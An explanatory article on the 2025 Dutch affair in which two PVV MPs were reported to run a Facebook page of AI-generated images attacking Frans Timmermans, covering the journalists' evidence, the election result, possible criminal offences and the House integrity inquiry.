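# The Facebook page of AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans run by PVV politicians, 2025

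## What reporters found: the page, the images and the people behind it

In October 2025, in the last two weeks before a Dutch general election, the weekly magazine De Groene Amsterdammer and the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that two sitting members of parliament ran an anonymous Facebook page full of AI-generated images. Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns belonged to the Partij voor de Vrijheid (Party for Freedom, PVV), the far-right party led by Geert Wilders. The images often targeted Frans Timmermans, who led GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint list of the Dutch green and labour parties. One image showed police leading Timmermans away in handcuffs, and some Facebook users replied to it with death threats. GroenLinks-PvdA filed a criminal complaint, Wilders apologised, and the page disappeared. No known court ruling establishes who made or posted the images, so the public evidence against the two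 MPs comes mainly from the reporters' work.

### The election and the candidate lists

Wilders founded the PVV in 2006 on opposition to Islam and immigration. He has lived under strict security for 21 years, according to DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025). The party came first in the November 2023 election and joined a four-party coalition. Wilders withdrew the PVV in June 2025 after his partners declined to sign his plan for stricter asylum rules. The government fell, and the Netherlands voted on 29 October for a new Tweede Kamer, the 150-seat lower house of parliament ("the House"). Timmermans, a former foreign minister and European Commissioner, was one of Wilders's main rivals. A day before the vote, DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader* described the PVV, GroenLinks-PvdA and the conservative-liberal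 VVD as neck-and-neck.

A Dutch voter picks one candidate from one party's list. The vote counts first towards the party's national total, and parties receive seats in proportion to those totals. Each party fills its seats from the top of its list down, although a candidate with enough personal votes can take a seat ahead of those ranked higher. A candidate in the twenties or thirties on the PVV list therefore had a real but uncertain chance of a seat.

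Boon was number 23 on the PVV's candidate list. DutchNews placed Crijns at 24, but DutchReview placed him at 34. The election result suggests 34 is correct, because the PVV won 26 seats, which would ordinarily have put number 24 in the House, and Crijns did not stay on as an MP. The College van onderzoek integriteit Tweede Kamer (2026), or Integrity College, the independent body that examines reports of breaches of the House's code of conduct, described Boon as a sitting member and Crijns as a former one. But a candidate can also turn down a seat, so only the official candidate list would confirm Crijns's position.

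### From one suspected MP to two

Boon's name first came up ten months before the election. By 11 December 2024, De Groene had published an article in which the journalist Eva Hofman concluded that one PVV MP, Boon, was "most likely" behind a set of Facebook groups. Her sentence is quoted in the Birdwatch Archive (2024), a collection of the corrections that users write under posts on X. The user who quoted it was objecting to a post that had left out "most likely" and presented the pages as Boon's.

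On the same day, Boon spoke in a House debate about another delay to a law on companies that hire out workers. The MP Patijn interrupted to ask whether he had anything to do with a Facebook page that carried a lot of fake news. Boon denied it and, according to the Integrity College's summary, confirmed that he did not stand behind the page, was not part of it and would never contribute to it. This is his clearest known statement about the page, and he made it before most of the evidence came out.

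De Groene returned to the subject on 16 October 2025, this time describing Boon and a fellow PVV MP as administrators of the page. The HEIO Consortium's *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2026), the final report of five organisations that monitored the campaign online, dates the discovery of both MPs to December 2024. The sentence from Hofman's first article contradicts this, because at that stage she named only one man, and with a reservation.

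De Volkskrant followed with its own report on 27 October, two days before the vote. It also identified the two MPs as the page's administrators and focused on the images of Timmermans and the replies under them. According to DutchNews, which summarised the article in English, the two men had secretly managed the page since 2014. Neither answered the newspaper's questions.

The page's full name was "Wij doen GEEN aangifte tegen Geert Wilders" ("We are NOT filing a complaint against Geert Wilders"). An *aangifte* is a report of a crime to the police. DutchNews printed the name with Timmermans in place of Wilders, which reverses the meaning, but the Integrity College, HEIO and DutchReview all have Wilders. EUobserver found it unclear which charges the name referred to, but the 2014 date suggests they concerned a chant Wilders led that March, when he had a crowd call for "fewer" Moroccans in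 the Netherlands. Thousands of people reported him to the police over it, so a page by that name would have been a show of support for him.

### The images and the replies

The handcuffs image, which showed Timmermans under arrest between two police officers, went up on 24 July 2025, three months before the election. More than 800 people liked it, according to de Volkskrant as cited by DutchNews, and the replies included at least ten death threats. One user wrote "Hang him" and another wanted a rope around his neck. HEIO reported "dozens" of death threats against Timmermans across the whole page.

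Other pictures portrayed him as taking from the Dutch to give to foreigners. DutchReview described one in which he passes cash from a white man to a Muslim couple. Leiden University's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025) described an image of him stealing money from white people's bags to give to refugees, which may be the same picture or a variation on it. Another image showed him posing beneath the word "CORRUPT".

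HEIO also found a constant stream of images aimed at migrants, minorities and political opponents other than Timmermans, including Henri Bontenbal, the leader of the Christian Democrats. Hofman showed similar pictures from far-right fan pages at an event in Groningen in May 2026, according to the University of Groningen's *What is real and what is fake, and does it even matter?* (2026). Some showed groups of supposed migrants threatening young blonde women, alongside texts promoting the PVV, and others showed them threatening an "ideal" Dutch family.

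Several of the reports call these pictures deepfakes, but the word is too strong for some of them. An AI-generated image is any picture that a generative model has made or altered, whether or not it could be mistaken for a photograph. A deepfake is an AI-generated image that shows a real person or event and could pass as authentic. A picture of Timmermans under arrest might meet that test, at least for somebody scrolling past it on a phone. A picture of him posing under a giant accusation is closer to a campaign poster or a cartoon. A picture of an invented blonde woman on an invented street doesn't depict a real person, even if it looks like a photograph.

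It is harder to tell whether the audience was fooled. In the Groningen account, Hofman reported that Facebook users reacted to the images as if they were real. She also called the images blatantly fake and argued that many users know this and don't mind, because the pictures match what they already feel about migration. Some commenters may have been fooled while others were not. The threats don't settle the question, because someone who writes "Hang him" under a picture of an arrest may believe the arrest happened or may simply hate the politician. Such comments may have been about as dangerous to Timmermans in either case.

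### How many people saw the page

HEIO counted 74 million views of the page between June and October 2025, with more than a million on some days. DutchNews, crediting de Volkskrant, reported 500,000 "unique visitors" a day, with peaks of over a million.

The view and visitor figures are probably the same numbers. 74 million views over the roughly 150 days from June to October is a little under half a million a day, and the peaks also match. Views seem to have become visitors by the time the English summary was written. The difference is large, because one person who scrolls past six pictures in an evening counts as six views but only one visitor. Nobody has published a figure for how many separate people the page reached, or how many of them could vote.

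In HEIO's data, the page had more engagement than any other political page on Facebook in the Netherlands, including the official party accounts and Wilders's own. Engagement here means likes, comments and shares, not views. HEIO collected the posts between 17 September and 29 October, so the ranking covers the campaign but not the July week when the handcuffs image appeared. DutchNews reported that Wilders had also used content from the page on his X account.

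### How the reporters tied the page to the two MPs

The best public description of the method comes from Hofman's talk in Groningen. She found an account that she identified as Boon's on Sora, a tool from the American company OpenAI that generates images and video from written instructions, known as prompts. Sora saved every prompt and made it public unless the user chose otherwise. The account's owner had evidently not changed the setting, so Hofman and her colleagues could read 174 of its prompts.

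The prompts are very strong evidence of what the account's user wanted, because they are that person's own instructions, written before anyone was asking questions. In one, translated by the University of Groningen, the user requested a hyper-realistic photo of "an attractive blonde woman" and described a group of young people with darker skin behind her, calling her name while she doesn't respond.

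The case then depends on whether the account was Boon's. The Groningen write-up credits this step to "journalistic research" without giving details. A username alone would be weak proof, since anybody can register under an MP's name, while an email address or a phone number would be much stronger. Hofman may well have had such proof, but readers of the public summaries can't check it and have to rely on her care as a reporter, which she showed in 2024 by writing "most likely" when she wasn't certain.

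Hofman reported that Boon posted the Sora images on Facebook pages with many thousands of followers. If pictures from the Sora account kept appearing on the page, the two were closely connected, but one person could have made the images and another posted them. Facebook does not normally publish the names of a page's administrators, so the claim that Boon ran the page, rather than just supplying it with images, needs evidence beyond the matching pictures. The Integrity College noted that both articles gave details of the search for those responsible. Its own summary of the articles used the conditional, saying that the two MPs "would be" the administrators.

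There is less evidence about Crijns, at least in the secondhand accounts that have reached the public. According to the Groningen write-up, Hofman and her colleagues found that at least two PVV MPs had generated fake images and posted them on fan pages. But the Sora account and the 174 prompts concern Boon, and the write-up gives no comparable evidence about Crijns and does not name him. In the sentence that survives from 2024, De Groene did not yet point to a second MP, but by October 2025 both it and de Volkskrant did.

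The public evidence does not show who typed the prompt for the image of Timmermans in handcuffs. De Volkskrant found the image on the page, and two newsrooms identified the page's administrators as Boon and Crijns. Hofman showed the image in her talk, but none of the prompts quoted in the write-up mentions Timmermans, so they do not connect it to Boon's account or anyone else's.

The page's disappearance is a further clue to who ran it, though how much it shows depends on the timing. DutchNews reported that the page went offline shortly after de Volkskrant approached the two MPs, Boon and Crijns. If that is right, someone who controlled the page reacted to questions that few people other than the MPs knew about, which is fairly strong circumstantial evidence. HEIO and DutchReview place the removal after GroenLinks-PvdA had made its complaint public, in which case any administrator could have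 removed the page after reading the news. DutchNews was summarising de Volkskrant, which had sent the questions, so its order of events is somewhat more likely.

The Integrity College wrote in its account of the uproar that both MPs denied involvement and chose not to answer questions. Hofman also asked Boon for a response and had received none by mid-2026. Silence proves little, since a lawyer might well advise it once a criminal complaint has been filed. Wilders's apology to Timmermans fits the reporters' account but adds no evidence of who did what.

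The number of outlets that repeated the story does not add much evidence either. DutchNews, DutchReview and Leiden University all drew on de Volkskrant, while HEIO credited De Groene with identifying the MPs and described de Volkskrant's article as a follow-up to the magazine's work. The reporting therefore comes from two newsrooms, and the second knew what the first had found. It is still much more than a rumour, because two professional publications named sitting MPs in the final weeks of a campaign, and neither MP is known to have offered another explanation for the Sora account.

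### What changed after the Pechtold photograph

The PVV had used doctored pictures of opponents before. In February 2017, a few weeks before that year's general election, Wilders posted a manipulated photograph of Alexander Pechtold, the leader of the liberal party D66, on Twitter. It showed Pechtold among demonstrators carrying signs in favour of sharia, though he had not been there. Wilders posted the picture under his own name, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible.

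Making that one picture took some skill. Somebody had to find suitable photographs of a demonstration and of Pechtold, then combine them so that the edit did not show. With a generator like Sora, a person can describe the scene in a few sentences and ask for another version if the first is not good enough. HEIO found that the Facebook page sometimes published dozens of new images in a day.

At that price the administrators could afford to experiment. They could post an image of a frightened blonde woman in the morning and one showing Timmermans as corrupt in the afternoon, then see which drew more reactions. HEIO described them quickly making more of the formats that succeeded. A party could always have hired illustrators to do something similar, but it would have needed a budget and a staff, and some of the staff might have revealed the work.

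## What politicians said and did, and how the vote went

Two days before the election, Wilders apologised to Timmermans for the images but announced no action against Boon or Crijns. Timmermans demanded that Wilders keep both men out of the next House. Boon kept his seat in the election, but Crijns did not. Timmermans resigned as leader of GroenLinks-PvdA after the vote.

### Wilders's apology

Wilders at first declined to comment. On the morning of 27 October, the day de Volkskrant's article appeared, he posted a short message on X. DutchNews translated his verdict as "inappropriate and scandalous" and DutchReview as "inappropriate and outrageous". He also apologized to "colleague Timmermans".

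English-language accounts differ over what Wilders condemned. DutchNews applied his words to the actions, while DutchReview applied them to the images. *Wilders biedt excuses aan voor AI-afbeeldingen van Timmermans* (Vié, 2025), in the newspaper NRC, also reported an apology for the images. Wilders could condemn the images without conceding that anyone in his party had made them, but party leaders don't usually apologise for pictures posted by strangers. He may have felt responsible for his MPs, or been thinking of the material from the page that he had used on his own account.

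He also said the page was offline, according to the Integrity College. He announced no measures against the two MPs, and DutchReview reported that he did not intend to remove them from the PVV's list. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he explained his own use of the page's content or said whether he had asked Boon and Crijns if the reports were true.

De Groene published its findings about the page's administrators on 16 October, but Wilders is not known to have apologised then. The story had become much harder to ignore by 27 October, because De Volkskrant had drawn attention to the death threats and GroenLinks-PvdA was taking the matter to the police.

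The PVV does not seem to have defended itself much. Boon and Crijns denied involvement, but there are no reports of Wilders repeating their denials, which would have been hard to reconcile with his apology. No PVV politician appears to have defended the pictures as satire. The Integrity College wrote that other members of the House also disapproved of the posts, but it did not name them.

### Timmermans's demands and the Rotterdam debate

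The apology did not satisfy Timmermans. On *Sven op 1*, a programme on the public station NPO Radio 1, he said he expected Wilders to act and make sure that Boon and Crijns did not return to parliament. His party said that politicians were facing more threats, including during this campaign, and that pages like this one contributed to them.

The two leaders met that evening at the Ahoy arena in Rotterdam, where the television programme *EenVandaag* and a student association held a debate in front of about 2,000 students. Rob Jetten of D66, Dilan Yeşilgöz of the VVD, Henri Bontenbal of the Christian Democrats (CDA) and Joost Eerdmans of the right-wing party JA21 also took part. Timmermans accused Wilders of running a "hate factory" and again demanded that he remove the two MPs from the list.

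The phrase shifted the accusation from two MPs to their leader. The page's output gives some support to the word "factory", but the evidence that Wilders ran it is much weaker. He used some of the page's content, which shows that he found it useful, but not that he ordered it or knew who was making it.

DutchReview's account of the debate centred on the clash over the images. *EFR/Eenvandaag lead candidates’ debate in Ahoy*, by Van der Schoor and Hofland, quotes students from the audience, none of whom mentioned the images. Some complained about the shouting, or about the lack of attention to climate change and student grants. One history student thought Timmermans had won because of what he said about Gaza, and that Wilders had done worst. A few interviews can't represent the audience, let alone the electorate, but they are a reason not to assume that voters cared about the affair as much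 as the press did.

### Damage to the House

Paul Bovend'Eert, an emeritus professor of constitutional law, told de Volkskrant that the affair was a "scandalous new low" for Dutch parliamentary democracy. He argued that if MPs could treat a colleague this way, the House itself would lose authority and dignity, at a time when public confidence in politics was already low.

Rough personal attacks are normal in politics, and most do not damage a parliament. Bovend'Eert objected to MPs spreading fake photographs of a colleague and then "provoking and allowing" death threats against him. A Facebook page's administrators can delete comments, so if Boon and Crijns ran the page, they could have deleted the threats as well as the picture. They would also have been acting anonymously against a colleague, who could not confront them about it.

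Bovend'Eert's prediction about public confidence is harder to assess. People who already distrusted politicians may have seen the affair as confirmation, but others may have been reassured that journalists uncovered it and that the party leader apologised. His judgment about how MPs ought to behave holds even if confidence in the House did not change.

He also found it "incomprehensible" that Wilders had not ousted the two MPs. Wilders, who lives under guard himself, knew better than almost any other Dutch politician what death threats can do to a person's life.

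### What a party leader could still do

By 27 October, Wilders could no longer take anyone off the list. Dutch parties submit their candidates weeks before an election and can't remove a name once the electoral authorities have approved the lists. Both men were already on the ballot papers, so Wilders could not have met the demand Timmermans made in the debate, if Timmermans meant it literally.

Timmermans's demand on the radio that the two men not return to parliament was more realistic. Wilders could have asked Boon and Crijns to promise publicly to decline any seat they won, which would then have gone to another PVV candidate. He could not have forced them to keep the promise, but breaking it would have been embarrassing.

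Wilders could also have expelled Boon and Crijns from the PVV's parliamentary group at once, since both were still MPs. Under Dutch law, a seat belongs to the MP rather than the party, so both would have kept their seats as independents. The PVV would have lost two seats, which gave Wilders a practical reason not to expel them.

Wilders had a reason to wait, since neither the police nor a court had established anything. But he could have suspended the politicians from the parliamentary group until they answered the reporters' questions, or at least promised to look into the matter after the vote. The choice was unusually personal because Wilders is the PVV's only formal member, so there were no other members who could overrule him or press him to act.

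### The result

D66 came first on 29 October, ahead of the PVV by 29,668 votes out of more than ten million. Each party won 26 seats. GroenLinks-PvdA finished fourth with 20. These were the results for the six parties whose leaders had debated in Rotterdam:

| Party | Votes 2023 | Votes 2025 | Seats 2023 | Seats 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D66 | 6.3% | 16.9% | 9 | 26 |
| PVV | 23.5% | 16.7% | 37 | 26 |
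| VVD | 15.2% | 14.2% | 24 | 22 |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | 15.8% | 12.8% | 25 | 20 |
| CDA | 3.3% | 11.8% | 5 | 18 |
| JA21 | 0.7% | 6.0% | 1 | 9 |

Wilders argued that the result entitled him to a part in government. On 5 November he told Wouter Koolmees, who was exploring possible coalitions, that D66 and the PVV should both get the chance to govern and that it was unjust to exclude parties in advance (Officiële Bekendmakingen, *Verslag gesprek de heer G. Wilders met verkenner W. Koolmees*, 2025). But GroenLinks-PvdA, the VVD and the CDA had said during the campaign that they did not want to govern with him. Jetten eventually formed a minority government of D66, the VVD and the CDA.

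Seven PVV MPs left the party in January 2026 and kept their seats, so the PVV was no longer the largest opposition party, according to the Star Tribune's *7 lawmakers quit Geert Wilders' far-right party in stunning setback*. Wilders told reporters that the seven disliked his plan for "hard opposition" to the new government. Gidi Markuszower, whose name the breakaway group took, told Brussels Signal (2026) that Wilders had lost his drive during the campaign and "wasn't present". These complaints about strategy and leadership don't connect the split to the Facebook page.

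Boon kept his seat from number 23 on the list, which was high enough because the PVV had 26 seats. Nine months after the apology, Wilders had not expelled him from the party, and the two were still working together. In July 2026 Boon, Wilders and De Roon (2026) jointly put written questions to the prime minister and the foreign minister about the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines.

Crijns did not return to parliament, and his place on the candidate list is enough to explain why. He was probably number 34, so he would have needed either about 17,600 personal votes or several vacancies among the candidates above him. Timmermans got half of what he had asked for, probably because the PVV had lost so many seats and not because Wilders did anything.

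Timmermans resigned as leader on election night. He took responsibility for the result, saying he had not persuaded enough people to vote for GroenLinks-PvdA and that it was time for a new generation. The party had hoped to finish first but lost five seats, which was reason enough to resign even without the images. By July 2026 he appears to have become a minister of state, an honorary title for distinguished politicians, judging by hostile written questions in Officiële Bekendmakingen about his conduct.

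### Why the votes do not reveal the effect

The affair could have changed votes in two ways. The pictures may have turned some people against Timmermans over the months when the page was drawing millions of views. The news that PVV politicians were behind it may then have turned other people against the PVV, mostly in the last two days before the election. These effects would have to be estimated separately.

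GroenLinks-PvdA lost three percentage points compared with 2023, and the PVV lost almost seven. The PVV had already been declining in the polls since March 2024, long before de Volkskrant's report. JA21 and Forum for Democracy, two other right-wing parties, together gained about 7.6 points, slightly more than the PVV lost. Many voters may have moved from the PVV to another party on the right, although national totals can't show which individuals switched.

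Wilders suspended his campaign on 10 October after hearing that he was a target of a suspected terrorist cell, and resumed it five days later. He missed debates on 10, 12 and 19 October, which gives some support to Markuszower's complaint that he was absent. Some right-wing voters may also have seen little point in voting for a party that most possible coalition partners had rejected.

GroenLinks-PvdA's loss also has several possible explanations. The list won 20 seats, below the 22 to 30 it had polled since the previous election. The affair may have hurt it late in the campaign, but it is equally possible that left-leaning voters moved to D66 once Jetten looked like the candidate best placed to beat Wilders. The campaign was moving quickly at the end. The day before the vote, DutchReview did not include D66, the eventual winner, among the three parties it considered neck-and-neck.

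No published poll appears to have asked voters whether the images or the reports about them changed their minds. Researchers would have learned most by surveying the same people shortly before 27 October and again after the election, and asking whether they had seen the page or heard about the two MPs. They could then have compared people who had heard the news with similar people who hadn't. That comparison would still have been imperfect, because people who follow political news closely differ from other voters in many ways. Asking people afterwards why they voted the way they did would be even less reliable, since they often don't know or give the reason that sounds best.

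A small effect could still have mattered. If about one in sixty PVV voters stayed home because of the affair, that would account for D66's entire lead. Such a change is less than a third of a percentage point of the national vote, too small for an ordinary poll of a few thousand people to detect. Wilders may therefore have lost first place because of the affair, but there is no good way to find out. It is less likely that he lost a place in government because of it, since the parties he needed had already turned him down.

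## What the law and the House's integrity inquiry could establish

GroenLinks-PvdA had reported Boon and Crijns to the police by 27 October 2025. No decision by prosecutors appears to have become public since. Sixteen people also reported the MPs to the House's Integrity College that autumn. The College set aside the case against Crijns, who had left the House, and Boon refused to answer its questions. Press accounts describe the College's inquiry as stalled.

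### The complaint to the police

An *aangifte* (criminal complaint) doesn't oblige prosecutors to charge anyone. Threats against national politicians normally go to the Team Bedreigde Politici (Threatened Politicians Team), a specialist unit of the police in The Hague. Neither the unit nor the Openbaar Ministerie (Public Prosecution Service) seems to have said publicly what happened to this complaint. The investigation may still be open, or prosecutors may have dropped it without an announcement.

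A criminal investigation could settle questions that the reporters could not. Detectives with the right authorisation can demand the names of a page's administrators from Facebook's owner, Meta, and the registration details of the Sora account from OpenAI. But companies keep data from deleted pages for a limited time, so the police could have lost the best evidence if they started slowly.

Prosecutors can normally bring a defamation case only if the injured person formally requests it within three months of learning about the offence. Press accounts name the party as the complainant and don't mention a separate request from Timmermans. He may well have made one, and no request is needed for insults to public officials over their work, an exception that might cover an MP.

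### Schermer's argument

Bart Schermer, a professor of law and digital technologies at Leiden, told de Volkskrant that publishing a fake photo of Timmermans's arrest was slander. He defined slander as "spreading falsehoods with the intent to damage someone's reputation" and said the maximum sentence was two years in prison. Leiden University stated his conclusion as fact in a headline, but in the article it described the images as a possible offence.

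Dutch law has several offences that might apply:

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| *Smaad* (defamation) | An intentional attack on someone's good name by accusing them of a specific fact, in order to make it public | 6 months |
| *Smaadschrift* | The same, in published writing or pictures | 1 year |
| *Laster* (slander) | Either of the above, by someone who knows the accusation is false | 2 years |
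| *Belediging* (simple insult) | An intentional insult, with or without a factual accusation | 3 months |

The two-year maximum sentence Schermer cites applies to *laster*, so his argument requires a specific accusation made by someone who knew it was false and intended to harm Timmermans's reputation.

The arrest image fits the offence best because it comes closest to a specific accusation. It realistically shows Timmermans in handcuffs between two police officers, which implies that the police suspect him of a crime, although it doesn't show which one. The word "CORRUPT" above his head in another picture is an accusation, but it doesn't identify anything he did. The image of him stealing from white people's bags shows a crime, but most people would take it as a comment on taxes and asylum policy.

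Knowledge of the falsehood should be the easiest part to prove. Someone who orders a picture of an invented arrest cannot claim to have believed it happened, as someone repeating a rumour might. An administrator who only posted someone else's picture might say that it fooled him too. That defence would be implausible from an MP, who would presumably have known if the police had arrested the leader of one of the largest parties in the House.

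Intent is more open to dispute. The administrators could say that they wanted to amuse their followers or criticise Timmermans's policies. But Dutch courts also find intent when someone knowingly accepts a considerable chance of causing the harm, and a fake arrest photo is very likely to harm a politician's reputation. The page's many other hostile pictures of Timmermans would support the prosecution's case for intent.

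Even if Schermer is right about the offence, a court would still have to decide who posted the image. He relied on de Volkskrant's reporting for the identity of the page's administrators.

### Satire, free expression and belief

The best defence is probably that the picture expressed a wish. Many of the page's followers thought Timmermans belonged in prison, and a picture of him in handcuffs could mean "this man should be arrested" rather than "the police arrested this man". European human rights law gives people wide freedom to criticise politicians, including through exaggeration and ridicule. This defence would be weaker for a realistic image without a caption or an obviously absurd detail.

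Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone believed the picture, because *smaad* concerns the accusation itself. Belief would still matter as evidence. If many commenters thought the arrest was real, a court could more easily conclude that the picture made a factual claim. If nearly everyone recognised a fake, as Hofman suggested many users did, the charge of *laster* would be harder to prove.

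Simple insult would then be an alternative, and there is a close precedent. In September 2022 Pepijn van Houwelingen, an MP for the far-right Forum for Democracy, posted a photograph of two ministers raising a flag for the UN's sustainable development goals, doctored so that the flag carried a swastika. According to DutchNews' *Forum voor Democratie MP loses appeal over Nazi flag tweet* (2026), he argued he was only warning against the "totalitarian" aims of the UN goals. A district court convicted him of insult in October 2024, and the appeal court in The Hague upheld the conviction in April 2026.

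The appeal judges rejected his claim that the tweet was protected speech. They also rejected his complaint that prosecutors had not pursued similar cases, because they did not find those cases comparable. His caption, which contrasted "the façade and the reality", made the image's political message fairly plain, but that message did not protect it.

The punishment was a €450 fine. The district court had suspended it, but the appeal court made him pay because the tweet had reached a wide audience and he had shown no insight into the harm. A conviction over the Timmermans images might bring a heavier penalty, since they were more numerous and drew death threats. But the small fine in this case is a reason not to expect the two years in prison that Schermer gave as the maximum.

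### Two other disputes over images

Prosecutors were more lenient about a picture that Wilders himself posted on X in August 2025, and dropped the case. One half showed a young blonde woman with the letters PVV, and the other an angry-looking older woman in a headscarf with the letters PvdA, for the Dutch labour party. Around 16,000 people complained about it, four times the previous record, according to NL Times' *Prosecutors drop case against Wilders over controversial election campaign post* (2026). Women's organisations and fourteen Muslim groups also filed criminal complaints.

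The OM examined the post under the laws against insulting a group and inciting hatred, discrimination or violence, and dropped the case in May 2026. It found that the picture had several possible meanings, including a political one. According to DutchNews' *Wilders won't be prosecuted for inflammatory social media posts*, the OM reasoned that the picture could illustrate the two parties' positions on Islam and migration, or show whose interests Wilders served. The OM accepted that many people found the image offensive, but said this did not decide whether it was criminal.

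The government had taken a similar position when MPs asked about the post. In a written answer (Tweede Kamer, 2025), it defended the freedom to make sharp or hurtful statements and left the judgment on this one to prosecutors and the courts. Some commentators opposed any prosecution. Collard (2025), in *Vervolgen van Geert Wilders vanwege tweevrouwen-tweet komt neer op intimidatie*, argued that prosecuting Wilders would amount to intimidation over a political opinion and weaken the liberal rule of law.

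This decision is of limited help to the administrators of the Facebook page. The two women were invented to stand for groups and parties, and the legal question was whether the picture attacked a group. Timmermans is a real person, and the arrest image showed him in a specific event that never happened. The decision is more relevant to the page's pictures of supposed migrants threatening blonde women, because prosecutors would probably have to judge them under the same laws on group insult and hatred.

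A decision by the OM is not always final, because Dutch law lets people with a direct interest ask an appeal court to order a prosecution. Universiteit Leiden's *Seeking justice is also democracy* (2025) describes a growing number of such cases. In June 2026 the national reporting centre Discriminatie.nl and six other organisations moved to force a prosecution of Wilders after all, according to Ground News' *Organizations want to force prosecution of Wilders over tweet after all* (2026). The Amsterdam appeal court had already ordered his prosecution once, in 2009, over earlier statements about Islam, and he was acquitted in 2011. Timmermans could use the same procedure if prosecutors dropped his party's complaint.

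Timmermans could also sue without waiting for prosecutors. The court artist Petra Urban received damages over a drawing of hers that someone had altered with AI. An artist can normally rely on copyright in such a dispute, whether or not the altered picture is insulting. Timmermans has no copyright in the images of himself, but he could argue that publishing them was unlawful and violated his right to object to harmful uses of his portrait. The standard of proof is lower in a civil case than in a criminal one, but he would still need to show who was responsible.

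### The threats under the images

The people who wrote the death threats are the most obvious suspects. A comment such as "Hang him" could be a criminal threat or incitement to violence, and Schermer said freedom of speech does not cover such comments. He also mentioned incitement to hatred, but that offence applies to hatred against groups defined by characteristics such as race or religion, so it is a poor fit for threats against a single politician.

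Schermer did not think the page's administrators were automatically liable for what other people wrote. He said this would change if they had created an environment in which threats could appear systematically, or if they had seen the threats and deliberately left them up. He thought there was a fair argument that the page met the first condition.

In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a French politician who had failed to remove other people's hateful comments about Muslims from his public Facebook wall during an election campaign. The comments were hate speech against a group, and the wall was clearly his.

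A prosecutor in the Dutch case would need to show that the administrators knew about particular threats. On a page with hundreds of thousands of views a day, they could plausibly say they had missed some comments. They would have more trouble explaining how they missed at least ten death threats under a single picture if those threats stayed up for three months. Records of when the administrators logged in, read replies or deleted comments would help show what they knew, but probably only Meta has them.

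### Parliamentary immunity

Article 71 of the Dutch constitution protects MPs from prosecution and civil claims over what they say in parliamentary meetings or submit to them in writing. This protection does not cover Facebook posts. The ordinary courts convicted Van Houwelingen for posting the swastika image while he was an MP.

Unlike Facebook posts, what MPs say in a House debate is covered by parliamentary immunity. An Amsterdam neighbourhood police officer reported the PVV MP Marjolein Faber for *smaad* and *laster* in September 2026 over remarks Faber had made about the officer in a debate. The OM decided not to investigate, according to Drimble's *OM begint geen onderzoek naar PVV'er Faber na aangifte wijkagent* (2026). If Faber was speaking in the House, immunity alone would explain that decision.

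Immunity would also cover Boon's denial in the House in December 2024, so prosecutors could not charge him over it even if they proved it false. Any consequences would have to come from voters, his party or the House.

### Whether the House's code covered the page

The House created the Integrity College in 2021, and the PVV opposed it from the beginning. When the House was due to appoint the first members, Gidi Markuszower, then a PVV MP, said his party did not want the College at all and questioned the College's own integrity, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Benoeming leden College van onderzoek integriteit*.

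The code has only four rules, which require MPs to act independently and in the public interest, refuse gifts meant to influence them, register outside jobs and income, and not misuse confidential information. The College therefore relied on an explanatory note to the first rule. The note tells MPs to avoid conduct that seriously harms the authority or dignity of the House.

That was a fairly weak basis. In 2024 the House moved the sentence from the code's section on scope to the notes. In its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the College van onderzoek integriteit complained that the move had made the sentence's status even less clear and asked the House to turn it into a proper rule. The College signed the report in February 2026, while it was still investigating Boon.

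In its report on Boon, the College van onderzoek integriteit Tweede Kamer required damage to the House as an institution, so harm to Timmermans alone would not be enough. It stressed that MPs have wide freedom in how they express their views and said it would review such expression only with restraint. It usually turns away reports about political statements, including 137 of the 314 reports it received in 2022.

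It opened this case because of the public uproar, the threats the posts were said to have caused and the possible effect on Timmermans's safety. It also took into account that other MPs had condemned the posts and that Wilders had apologised. Several of these reasons concern how people reacted to the news reports, and none of them establishes what Boon did.

### Boon and the College

Different members of the public filed the sixteen reports in October and November 2025. They accused the two MPs of using AI to make images of a colleague and then denying it. They also argued that the images had improperly influenced public opinion and put Timmermans at risk of violence.

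The College combined the reports and set aside the one against Crijns, a former MP. Yet *Klacht over niet registeren nevenfuncties en eventuele neveninkomsten door (voormalig) Kamerlid Dekker* (College van onderzoek integriteit, 2023) found that another former MP had failed to register three outside positions, but recommended no sanction because he had left. The College could perhaps also have ruled on Crijns's conduct without recommending a sanction, although it may have had less reason to begin a difficult inquiry into someone the House could no longer punish.

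The College spoke to Boon twice and repeatedly sent him written questions. After their first conversation, it gave him copies of the sixteen reports without the complainants' personal details. Boon objected, saying he wanted to check that these people existed. When the College asked how he would do this, he said he could drive past their homes, ring the doorbell, look them up on Google or email them. The College called this inappropriate. It considered checking the reports its own job and thought handing over the details would violate the complainants' privacy.

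Some press coverage misreported this exchange. Omroep Brabant's story, carried by Drimble as *PVV'er Boon wilde collega-Kamerleden thuis opzoeken na klachten AI-beelden* (2026), had a headline about Boon wanting to visit fellow MPs at home. The College's report concerns the people who had complained, whom its annual report describes as citizens.

Boon also objected to how the College had treated him and how it had recorded their conversations. On 12 April 2026 he wrote that he saw no basis for working further with its current members. The College answered on 1 May that it would continue without him, and a planned third conversation never took place. It closed the inquiry on 17 June and sent him a draft report a week later. He had four weeks to respond but did not. The final report is dated 31 July, and the Tweede Kamer published it on 14 September.

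### How the inquiry ended

The College has no power to investigate crimes and must treat reports confidentially. It depends on public sources and on whatever the MP chooses to tell it. Here the main public sources were the articles in De Groene and de Volkskrant. Without Boon's answers, the College had little to check the reporters' findings against, so its report cannot count as independent confirmation of them.

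Accounts of the outcome suggest that the College did not establish a breach, but an inquiry that ends for lack of evidence does not clear Boon either. Omroep Brabant described the inquiry as stranded, and De Stentor's story, in Drimble's *PVV-kamerlid weigert te praten over AI-plaatjes van Frans Timmermans* (2026), blamed Boon's silence. The columnist Tycho van der Vorst, in *Kindermoraliteit in de Kamer*, wrote sarcastically that Boon's refusal had worked, since there was no proof that he had acted without integrity. None of them mentions a recommended sanction, and the House does not appear to have voted on one.

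MPs have a duty to cooperate with the College, but the College treats a refusal as a reason for a heavier sanction only if it has first found a breach of the code. An MP can therefore be better off saying nothing when the College needs the MP's own answers to establish a breach. The criminal complaint gave Boon another reason to stay silent, because the College could have published anything he told it in a report that prosecutors could read.

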